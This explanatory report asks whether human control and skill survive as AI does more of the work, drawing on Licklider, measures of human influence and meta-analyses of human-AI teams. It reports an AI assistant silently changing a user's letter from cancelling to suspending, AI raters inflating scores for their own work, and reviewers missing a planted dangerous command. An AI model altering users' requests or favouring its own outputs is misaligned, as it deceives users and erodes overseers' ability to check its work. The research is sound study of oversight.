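# Whether Human-AI Collaboration Stays Commensal as AI Does More of the Work

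## What it means for a collaboration to be commensal

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. People usually describe it as a division of labour in which the person directs and the machine executes. Direction means choosing the goal, setting the standard of success, selecting among results, and deciding to accept or stop. Execution means producing the moves, code, text or proof that the direction calls for. As AI systems do more of the work, it becomes less obvious that this arrangement leaves people unharmed and in charge.

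A software project at OpenAI is a nearly pure case. In late August 2025 a small team of engineers, three at first, began building an internal product under the rule that no human would write any of the code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them.) *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team estimated that building it took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have. Lopopolo summarized the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." The engineers decided what to work on, turned user feedback into criteria that a change had to meet, and checked the results. Codex regularly worked on a single task for more than six hours, often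 while the engineers slept.

To remain unharmed and in charge, these engineers would have to keep making choices that change what the product becomes, and be able to tell when it is wrong even if Codex reports that it is fine. After years of writing no code, they would still have to know enough about software to do both. Lopopolo, who works for the company that makes Codex, gives plenty of figures on output but none on what the engineers could still do without Codex.

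### The biological terms

Biologists call a persistent interaction between different organisms a symbiosis, and they sort symbioses by who gains and who loses. Cheam and Nishiguchi (2024), in *Symbiosis*, give examples of the main types. In commensalism, one partner gains and the other is unaffected. To complete their life cycle, for example, certain Amazonian frogs need to lay their eggs in the fruit capsules of the Brazil nut tree, which neither helps nor harms the tree. In mutualism, both partners gain. Fig wasps pollinate fig trees, which give the wasps food and a place for their eggs. In parasitism, one partner gains at the other's expense, as when *Varroa* mites feed on the body fluid of honey bees.

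The boundaries are not sharp. Cheam and Nishiguchi prefer to think of a continuum and note that commensals can become parasites when they get the opportunity. Mathis and Bronstein (2020), in *Our Current Understanding of Commensalism*, place commensalism at the centre of that continuum and define it by the absence of a *net* effect on the second species. A net effect of zero can consist of a benefit and a harm that cancel out, and either can change.

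In this report, a collaboration is commensal if AI's growing share of the work leaves people with no less control or skill than they had before. The term is adapted from biology, and people correspond to the host, the species that is neither helped nor harmed. The fit is loose, because people normally use AI to gain something, such as more software in less time. The definition sets those gains aside, and it does not depend on whether an AI system can gain anything. An arrangement that makes someone richer but erodes their ability to direct the work is therefore not commensal.

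Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe one way a harmless arrangement might become harmful. A person with a question can investigate the world or ask a machine, which takes less effort but is less reliable. Every question gives the machine information about the person and their surroundings, so its guesses become more plausible. Meanwhile, the person gets worse at investigating, so investigating takes more effort and they ask the machine more often. Investigating was also their only way to check the machine's answers. The machine has then gained information while the person has lost an ability, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold call characteristic of parasitism. The mechanism is plausible, but the study is weak evidence that it operates in real life because its users are simulated learners whose knowledge takes one of two values. Some researchers reject the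 vocabulary of symbiosis and, as *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) notes, describe the relationship as exploitation of labour.

### Licklider's division of labour

The idea that people would keep directing the work is much older than today's systems. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would form a partnership as close as that of the fig tree and its wasp. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. They would also handle the very unlikely situations for which the machine had no routine. Machines would do the "routinizable" work of turning hypotheses into models, testing the models against data, running simulations and plotting graphs.

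Licklider expected this to enlarge the human part because of a record he kept in 1957 of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think. Once, it took several hours of calculation to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what they meant. Whether the clerical work was feasible also often determined which problems he attempted. A machine that took over that work would therefore free time for thinking and widen the choice of problems. Licklider admitted that one self-observer is a very small sample, but his argument is still the best one for expecting that a person who hands over execution will end up doing more of the directing.

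Licklider did not expect this division of labor to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would manage militarily significant thinking by themselves by 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The computers of 1960 halted when they met an alternative that no programmer had foreseen, so they depended on people to anticipate the alternatives. Licklider also described a less attractive arrangement, "humanly extended machines", which he did not count as symbiosis. Designers had meant to automate these systems fully, and the people in them do whatever proved infeasible to automate and are there more to help than to be helped.

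Two other traditions give the person a different role. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, asked how to make someone better able to approach, comprehend and solve a complex problem. He wanted to improve the combination of a trained human with artifacts, language and methods, and the computer was one artifact among others. Comprehension is part of Engelbart's definition, so a correct answer that its user cannot follow would be a partial success at most. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea of computers as partners, writing that they "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, although designers have long assumed that more automation must mean less control. He wants systems that are high in both, such as surgical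 robots that let a surgeon make more precise incisions. If that is right in general, machines could do more of the work without anybody losing control. But the surgical robot is a favourable example, because the surgeon is at work throughout the operation, whereas Codex runs overnight.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the current debate over whether AI is a tool or a teammate back to Licklider and Engelbart. Licklider expected people to make the leading contributions and gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, so Tong goes too far in reading Licklider's machine as a co-equal partner. Executives have meanwhile moved away from Shneiderman's view. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool.

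### The stages of a shared task

"Direction" covers several decisions, which AI has taken over at different rates. A task can be split into six stages: choosing the goal, specifying what would count as success, generating candidate results, selecting among them, checking the selected one, and accepting it or stopping. Generating is execution, checking provides the evidence for acceptance, and the other four stages are direction. A person who gives up checking therefore has to rely on someone else's word when deciding whether to accept the result.

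| Stage | Licklider's proposal | The OpenAI project, from Lopopolo |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | People | Engineers set priorities |
| Specify | People define the criteria | Engineers write acceptance criteria; agents write the tools that enforce the rules |
| Generate | People offer hypotheses; machines calculate, simulate and plot | Agents write all code, tests and documentation |
| Select | People judge what the machine offers | Agents choose how to implement a change, within strict rules |
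| Check | Machines test models against data; people evaluate | Agents do almost all the reviewing; engineers validate outcomes |
| Accept or stop | People | Agents often merge their own changes, and escalate when a case needs human judgment |

The OpenAI project also shows why the machine's share of the work spreads from one stage to the next. Once Codex generated code faster than anyone could test it, human checking became the bottleneck. The team therefore gave Codex the means to run the application, read its logs, and record videos of a bug and its repair. Waiting for a person to approve each change then became the main delay, so the team reduced the points where a change had to wait. Lopopolo says that this would be irresponsible in a project with low output but is often right in one where mistakes are easy to correct. The engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code,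 until they wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to apply them in the background. People can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. The engineers' preferences still shape the product, but through rules they wrote earlier.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the same progression as five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They imagine someone asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the research and gets suggestions for search queries. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out, and may be unable to take over. The model and its tools are the same in every version, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy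 is a decision for the designer and does not follow automatically from capability. That supports Shneiderman's belief that design matters. But they define autonomy as operating without the user's involvement, so on their scale more autonomy for the agent does mean less involvement for the user.

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which Shneiderman reprints in order to criticise it. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level seven it acts and then informs the human. Many programmers went through a similar change in August 2026, when new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default no longer asked users on individual and team plans to approve each action. An automated check now decides which actions go ahead, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)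 describes.

### Added value, influence and retained skill

A person can occupy a stage of the work and make no difference there, so knowing who occupies a stage does not settle who is in charge. Three tests are more informative. Added value is how much better the joint result is than the AI's result without the person. Influence is how much the result would change if the person had chosen differently, and information theory offers formulas for it. Retained skill is what the person can still do and judge without the AI.

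A person can decide what an AI system makes without improving its quality. Suppose an AI system writes equally good music in any style, and a listener asks for a string quartet rather than a march. The request doesn't make the quartet any better, but the quartet would not exist without it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real case close to this. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, without active human intervention. The compiler would not exist if Carlini had asked for a database instead. The example is imperfect because whoever sets up such a run also affects how well it goes.

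In the opposite case, a person approves everything and decides nothing. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests, though this proves little by itself because most of the requests were probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one request was secretly replaced by a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic was arguing for fewer such requests when it published this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so people with more to lose may do better. Still, for most of these testers, approval did not depend on what the command would do. Users are much more selective when the agent shows them a plan for the work, rejecting 39% of plans, so the same person can have real influence over the specification and almost none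 over the individual actions.

People can also retain a skill while losing influence. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People don't forget what a destructive command looks like within one session, so the testers' skill was presumably intact while their influence fell. Losing skill while keeping influence is harder to notice, because it wouldn't show up in this year's output. An engineer who learned to program by hand may write excellent acceptance criteria for Codex today, and so have a lot of influence, while the knowledge behind those criteria slowly goes out of date. A newcomer to the same team may never acquire that knowledge. Both are forms of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to gain one, because a machine does the work that would exercise it.

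Whether a collaboration is commensal depends on how much influence and skill the person keeps. The definition doesn't require the person to add value, so someone who no longer improves the result could in principle keep both. Added value does affect how long the arrangement is likely to last. An employer who pays for someone's judgment and gets no better result from it has a reason to stop paying, whereas the fig tree cannot reproduce without its wasp.

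## Measuring how much a person decides in a joint result

Most attempts to measure a person's influence use information theory, the branch of mathematics that treats information as the removal of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information a fair coin toss reveals. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and an event that was certain to happen carries none.

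If an AI system writes eight drafts and a person picks one, the pick supplies at most 3 bits of information on average, because log₂ 8 = 3. It supplies that much only if the person was equally likely to pick any of them. Someone who takes the first draft 65% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time, supplies an average of about 1.9 bits. Information theorists call this average the entropy of the choice and write it H. The length of the drafts makes no difference, so a choice among eight novels also supplies at most 3 bits on average.

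A reviewer who approves 98% of an agent's proposals supplies only about 0.14 bits of information per decision on average. Each approval carries about 0.03 bits because it was almost certain, and each refusal carries about 5.6, but refusals are rare. A reviewer who approves half of the proposals supplies 1 bit per decision, about seven times as much. By the same arithmetic, the Claude Code users who approved 97% of permission requests supplied about 0.19 bits per request. They rejected 39% of plans, so they supplied about 0.96 bits per plan. All these figures are upper limits on useful influence, because a reviewer who refuses one proposal in fifty at random supplies as many bits as one who refuses the same share but picks only the dangerous ones.

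### The share of a text that comes from the prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, applied this idea to writing. Call the person's input x and the finished text y. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole, from which follows its information, I(y). The calculation is then repeated with the person's input in view, which gives a smaller number, I(y|x). The difference between the two, I(x; y), is the information that the text shares with the input. The human contribution is that difference as a share of the total:

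φ = I(x; y) / I(y)

If a text carries 1,000 bits without the prompt and 400 with it, φ is 0.6. φ is high when someone pastes in a finished essay and asks for light polishing, and low when they type a two-word topic.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had a language model polish the full text or write the piece from only a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order in every domain. The order also held when one model scored text that another had written, which matters because companies often keep their models' probabilities secret. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 93% and one request for creative writing scored 16%.

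Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and their majority verdict agreed with φ in 96% of them. That figure excludes the closest cases, because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Their instructions also defined human contribution as the human's share of the information in the output. This is the definition behind φ, so the annotators' agreement can't show that it is the right one. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

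Because φ is a share, it also falls whenever the machine writes more. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer articles from the same titles, the scores fell. A person who gives the same instructions while the machine's output grows tenfold would therefore seem to be losing influence, even if they had not given up any decisions.

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed a more serious problem, which is that a person can raise φ without contributing anything of substance. To a prompt that supplied only a title, they added eight random codes such as PX-7A9-A11 and asked the model to copy them into the article. Such a code is easy to predict with the prompt but almost impossible to guess without it, so φ counts nearly all of it as the person's contribution. With one model, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, a larger gain than from supplying a summary of the article.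 They then scored the same articles with the codes hidden from the evaluating model. For another model, the average fell from 85% human to 15%, although the text was identical.

This happens because φ averages over the parts of a text, weighting each part by how hard it is to guess. In an example from Amin and colleagues, the body of an article holds four fifths of the information and scores 0.40, and a string of codes holds the other fifth and scores 0.95, so the whole scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. An argument that the entire article depends on gets no more weight than a code that is equally hard to guess.

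They also prove a limit on every method that relies on the transcript alone. A person may have typed the prompt or pasted it from another AI system, and the transcript looks the same either way. If the person's true contribution is c in the first case and zero in the second, any single estimate must be wrong by at least c/2 in one of them. Better models don't help, because the transcript doesn't record how the prompt was produced. Even a prompt that someone typed unaided may reflect AI influence, since AI suggestions can shift a writer's opinions.

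The baseline of φ is questionable too. It compares the text with what a model would write given no context, whereas every user at least names a task. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) starts instead from what a model writes given only the task description. The method lists the facts in a document, has the model rebuild the document from the list, and removes facts until the rebuilt version is no more surprising than what the model wrote from the task description alone. The score is the share of facts removed. For 100 newspaper articles the median was 0.7, compared with 0 for articles the model had written from the headlines. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back made little difference. This baseline is better than φ's for judging who steers, because it credits people only with what the model would not have supplied anyway. But an irrelevant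 fact would presumably still earn credit if it was surprising enough, and text from a different AI model also earns some.

### Responsibility for a joint decision

Many joint results are decisions rather than texts, such as whether to fire a weapon or reject a part on a production line. For these, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of causal responsibility, meaning the person's actual share in determining what happens. They distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties for which the person is accountable. If Y is the machine's classification and Z is the action that follows, the human share is

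Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The score is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the operator's choices are unrelated to the machine's output. If the machine recommends acting half the time, and the operator overrules one in twenty of its recommendations to act and one in twenty of its recommendations not to act, the score is about 0.29.

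Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who always makes the final decision. The operator and the machine each have separate, noisy evidence. The sensitivity of each is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for targets and for non-targets. A rational operator gives the machine's classification more weight the more sensitive the machine is. When the machine is much more sensitive than the operator, the operator's evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh its classification. The action then becomes predictable from the machine's output, so the operator's share in the result disappears.

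Douer and Meyer prove that the operator's share tends to zero as the machine's sensitivity grows relative to the operator's. In their numerical example, the share falls below 20% once the machine is twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero at three times. The operator still has a veto but no good reason to use it.

This result assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and weighs each kind of error as its designers did. An operator who weighs the errors differently should rely on the machine less, even when it is better at telling targets from non-targets. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share was below 10% when the two had similar thresholds for action, and rose to 40–50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. People who know much less than a machine can therefore still have a large influence on what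 happens, if their priorities differ from its designers' and they know it.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with the behaviour of 60 students. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with a red or green light as the machine's advice. In most conditions their share of the decision was fairly close to the prediction, but students who had poor evidence of their own and an accurate machine had a share of 46%, when the model predicted 12%. Their extra influence did not improve their decisions, which had an effective sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 if they had simply followed the light. A high score therefore doesn't show that the person is useful, since someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%.

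Hu-Bolz and Stovold use related measures to look for parasitism over many rounds of interaction. They simulate a user, a machine and the user's surroundings as three players in a repeated game. They can then calculate transfer entropy, which is how much one player's past improves a prediction of another's next state that already uses that other player's own past. In one configuration, information flowed strongly from the user to the machine and hardly at all back, while the machine's uncertainty shrank. They call this parasitic behaviour. However, they had chosen the settings so that the machine would barely affect the user, and they have not yet calibrated the model on real people.

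Even a calibrated measure could not distinguish a parasitic relationship from a person dictating to an obedient typist, because both produce the same one-way flow. To tell them apart, one would have to measure separately whether the person was losing the ability to manage alone.

### Replacing the person or the instruction

Bits measure how hard a choice was to predict, which may have little to do with how much depends on it. When a client asks for medical software for patients rather than hospitals, the word "patients" determines the purpose of the whole project, but it supplies only one bit if the two requests were equally likely. A list of forty random product codes supplies hundreds of bits, even if nothing in the project depends on the codes.

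A more direct way to measure how much a choice mattered is to replace it, run the work again and compare the results. Replacing the instruction shows how much it shaped the result, while replacing the person with someone else or an AI system shows whether it mattered who was choosing. The client's one bit mattered a lot by this test, because software for hospitals would be a different product. Removing the random codes from one of Amin and colleagues' articles would not change its argument.

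*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes a test of this kind. People tried to reproduce a target picture using either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and those with the newer model came closer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which closed about half of the gap. The remaining 48% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. This gain was small in absolute terms, 0.0079 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, but it shows that much of the benefit of a stronger model can depend on how people instruct it.

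Researchers can also replace the person with an AI system at a single stage. A review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), reports an experiment in which people and AI systems wrote code in successive rounds. Letting an AI system select among the results did not lower quality as long as a human still wrote the instructions, even though the AI raters gave inflated scores and preferred their own work. The human selectors apparently added nothing to quality, but they may still have influenced the outcome, since two selectors can choose different programs that are equally good.

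*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) formalizes the idea for bad outcomes. It compares a policy under which a machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human with a policy under which a human decides everything. The first policy is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely, with the blame reduced for the effort it saves. A particular error counts as avoidable if the human-only policy would not have produced it. This method replaces the machine with a person, whereas measuring the person's contribution would require replacing the person with a machine.

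AI systems give different answers to the same instruction, so before substituting another instruction, one has to repeat the original several times to see how much the results vary by chance. This is cheap for a picture but expensive for a project like Carlini's compiler, at $20,000 a run. How much a person seems to decide also depends on the substitute. An engineer may seem to matter much less next to a colleague with the same training than next to a random instruction. The most useful comparison for finding out whether people still direct the work is with what the AI system would do if nobody chose, which is close to Sharma and colleagues' baseline. This comparison can still mislead when the system would have proposed the same goal by itself. The person then seems to have changed nothing, although the system would have pursued another goal if they had chosen one.

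When rerunning the work is impractical, the next best evidence is a record of who proposed what. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 real conversations in which people programmed, analysed data, wrote or planned with a chatbot. They used a language model to break each goal into small, checkable requirements and trace which side introduced each one or led the other to introduce it. People did 75% to 89% of the goal-shaping, and the AI systems did 96% to 99% of the execution. This is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed.

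The AI systems rarely shaped the overall goal, but in data analysis they introduced 47% of the individual requirements. In a separate set of conversations, agents that worked more autonomously introduced only about 6%. An agent that does more of the work therefore doesn't necessarily set more of the goals. The comparison is rough, because the two sets involved different models and users. Users apparently have a poor sense of how much they are deciding. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, the participants' estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

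Counting requirements has the same flaw as counting bits, because some requirements matter far more than others. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) also points out that a record of contributions cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment that AI helped shape causes harm.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where the person who signs a decision is often not the one who made it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each make an effort to learn which of several projects is worthwhile. Some projects would be disastrous, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than choose at random. If the boss is informed, they choose the project they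 prefer. Otherwise, they approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided the two have similar enough interests to make this better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority. A boss with more subordinates to supervise learns less about each project, so real authority shifts to the subordinates even though formal authority stays the same.

A person who approves work they cannot assess is in the position of the uninformed boss. Their approval may be sensible, and nothing can go ahead without it, but the AI system determines the content of the decision. Douer and Meyer's operator is an extreme case, with complete formal authority and a causal share near zero.

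The person may be worse off than the boss in two ways. The boss could become informed by working harder, but someone never trained to read a proof or a large program may have no practical way to do so. The boss also usually has some idea of what the subordinate wants, whereas if an AI system's aims diverge from the person's without any visible sign, the person will go on approving its proposals. The formal right to decide is still worth keeping because the person can refuse a plan or insist on one they understand, though refusing everything gives them only crude control over the result.

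People can lose real authority even over work they are able to assess. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant changed a letter's request from cancelling something to suspending it. Participants had the right to decide what to send and were able to read and assess the letter. Of the 60 people given this assistant, 52 sent a letter, almost the same proportion as among people whose assistant followed instructions, and 45 sent the altered version. Afterwards, 11 of these 45 said they wanted to cancel, so they had authorised something they did not want. The other 34 said they wanted a suspension, but they were asked after sending the letter. Some may have noticed the change and accepted it, while others may have adjusted their stated wishes to fit what they had sent.

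### Whether prompts make someone an author

Copyright law treats control as a yes-or-no question. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that merely supplying prompts does not make someone the author of what an AI system produces. Amin and colleagues cite this conclusion in arguing that information and authorship are different. The Office reasoned that prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that the system determines how to express them. It compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any one of them. Similarly, the 3 bits from the person choosing among eight drafts determine which draft is kept but none of its wording.

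The Office said people can still claim authorship of their own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the output, of the changes they make afterwards, and of a creative arrangement of the generated pieces. It also said that future systems might give users enough control through prompts to change its conclusion. Xie and colleagues caution that editing, selecting and compiling may also matter for copyright, although φ measures the information in the input.

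In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the best-known lawsuit over AI authorship, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author, so the court did not need to decide how much a person must contribute. A suit that the artist Jason Allen filed in Colorado in 2024 does raise that question. Allen reports entering at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not disclaim the generated parts. By the Office's reasoning, the number of prompts does not matter, and Allen would need to show that they determined what the picture looks like. One way to check would be to enter the same prompts again and see how much the picture changed.

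## When a human partner improves the result and when it worsens it

A person's added value can be negative, as it was for the students who overruled an accurate light when judging factory items.

### Errors caught and correct answers overturned

Consider an AI system that answers a series of questions and a person who can overrule any of its answers. The person improves the result only if the errors they fix outnumber the correct answers they overturn. As an illustration, suppose they catch and fix 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the outcome depends on how good the AI is:

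| | AI that is 90% accurate | AI that is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the person fixes | 60 | 6 |
| Correct AI answers | 900 | 990 |
| Correct answers the person overturns | 27 | about 30 |
| Final accuracy | 93.3% | 96.6% |

The person is equally good at the job in both columns. But with the more accurate AI, there are only 10 errors to find and 990 correct answers the person could wrongly change, so they make the result worse.

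In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person fixes, and w the share of its correct answers that they overturn. The person adds value when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

which is the same as saying that e must be greater than w / (w + c). For the person in the table, the break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If the AI makes fewer errors than that, they would do better to leave its answers alone. To improve on the 99% accurate AI while still fixing 60% of its errors, they would have to overturn fewer than about one in 165 of its correct answers. A partner can thus turn from a help into a hindrance without getting any worse, which is why chess, where humans and engines have played as teams since 1998, is such a useful test case.

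In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond when an AI system disagrees with them. They pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

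Over 1,000 cases, people with these average rates would fix about 104 of the AI's errors and overturn about 139 of its correct answers. The pair would get about 735 cases right, compared with 770 for the AI alone. Such people have a break-even error rate of about 29%, far above the illustrative 4.8%, mainly because they overturn 18% of the AI's correct answers rather than 3%. Results varied a lot, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice beat the AI.

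### Why a better AI can leave less for the person to add

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains such losses with a model of how people combine evidence. The person and the AI each have some evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each side's evidence is a number, positive if it favours yes, negative if it favours no, and further from zero the stronger it is. The person multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is positive or no if it is negative.

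Someone who chose the weights perfectly would never do worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. They would do better unless the AI's evidence already included everything they knew. In this model, a loss therefore always comes from bad weighting. People may give the AI's evidence too little weight, or they may count some evidence twice because they don't realise that the AI is relying on facts they have already considered. Double-counting can even make a more capable AI harmful, because the person has more evidence to count twice.

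Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. They behaved almost identically with both AIs. Teams were about as accurate as Llama alone but clearly less accurate than GPT-4o alone, which matches the pattern in the table above, where the AI improved and the person stayed the same. Better-calibrated trust would have recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Both AIs are now old, and if people still trust AI this little, the gap between the AI alone and the team should be wider with current ones.

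### What pooled experiments have found

Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a human with AI does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which the team does better than either one alone. Synergy is the harder test because the team must also outperform the AI.

The largest body of evidence on when a human partner improves or worsens the result comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It presents a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which AI agents find and read the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, the meta-analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, if people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation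 of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 65.

AI clearly helped people, with an augmentation effect of g = 0.53. But the synergy effect was g = −0.35, meaning that human-AI teams did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. The synergy estimate is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. It is still negative, at −0.20, when the outlying experiments are excluded.

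An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found a g of −0.23 for synergy across 370 results from experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used non-generative AI. The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so the difference between their results is not evidence that teams have got worse. But the analyses have almost no studies in common, so the pattern has persisted even though the technology has changed.

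The 2024 analysis also found that the result depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. Synergy was 0.46 when the human was better and −0.54 when the AI was. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Since the AI's error rate was the same, the difference must come from how well people chose which answers to overrule. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI with it.

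Other recent experiments have mostly had similar results. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people guided by a lie detector that was 90% accurate scored only 76%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let 192 people question a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and people's final answers were right 71% of the time. People moved towards the model's answers less when it was wrong, but not by enough to outperform it. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone.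 They concluded that people had probably answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it improves on the chatbot alone only as long as people know things the chatbot doesn't.

There are exceptions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who used AI to review default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, caught most of the AI's mistakes. They generally did better than people or AI alone, even though the AI was better than unaided people on every requirement. In the quiz experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with just over a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers,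 so people helped mainly by choosing between them.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge limits to the averages in *AutoAnalysis*. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from augmentation, which may mean that disappointing small studies went unpublished and that the average of 0.53 is too high. More than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The AI agents may also have missed or misread papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

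The averages don't cover how people's skills change over time either, though a reviewer who loses the skill to catch errors will fix fewer of them next year. For this reason, *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should also evaluate the lasting effects of an interaction.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

These results may underrate the human partner, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, after re-analyzing all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions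 that gave people this feedback.

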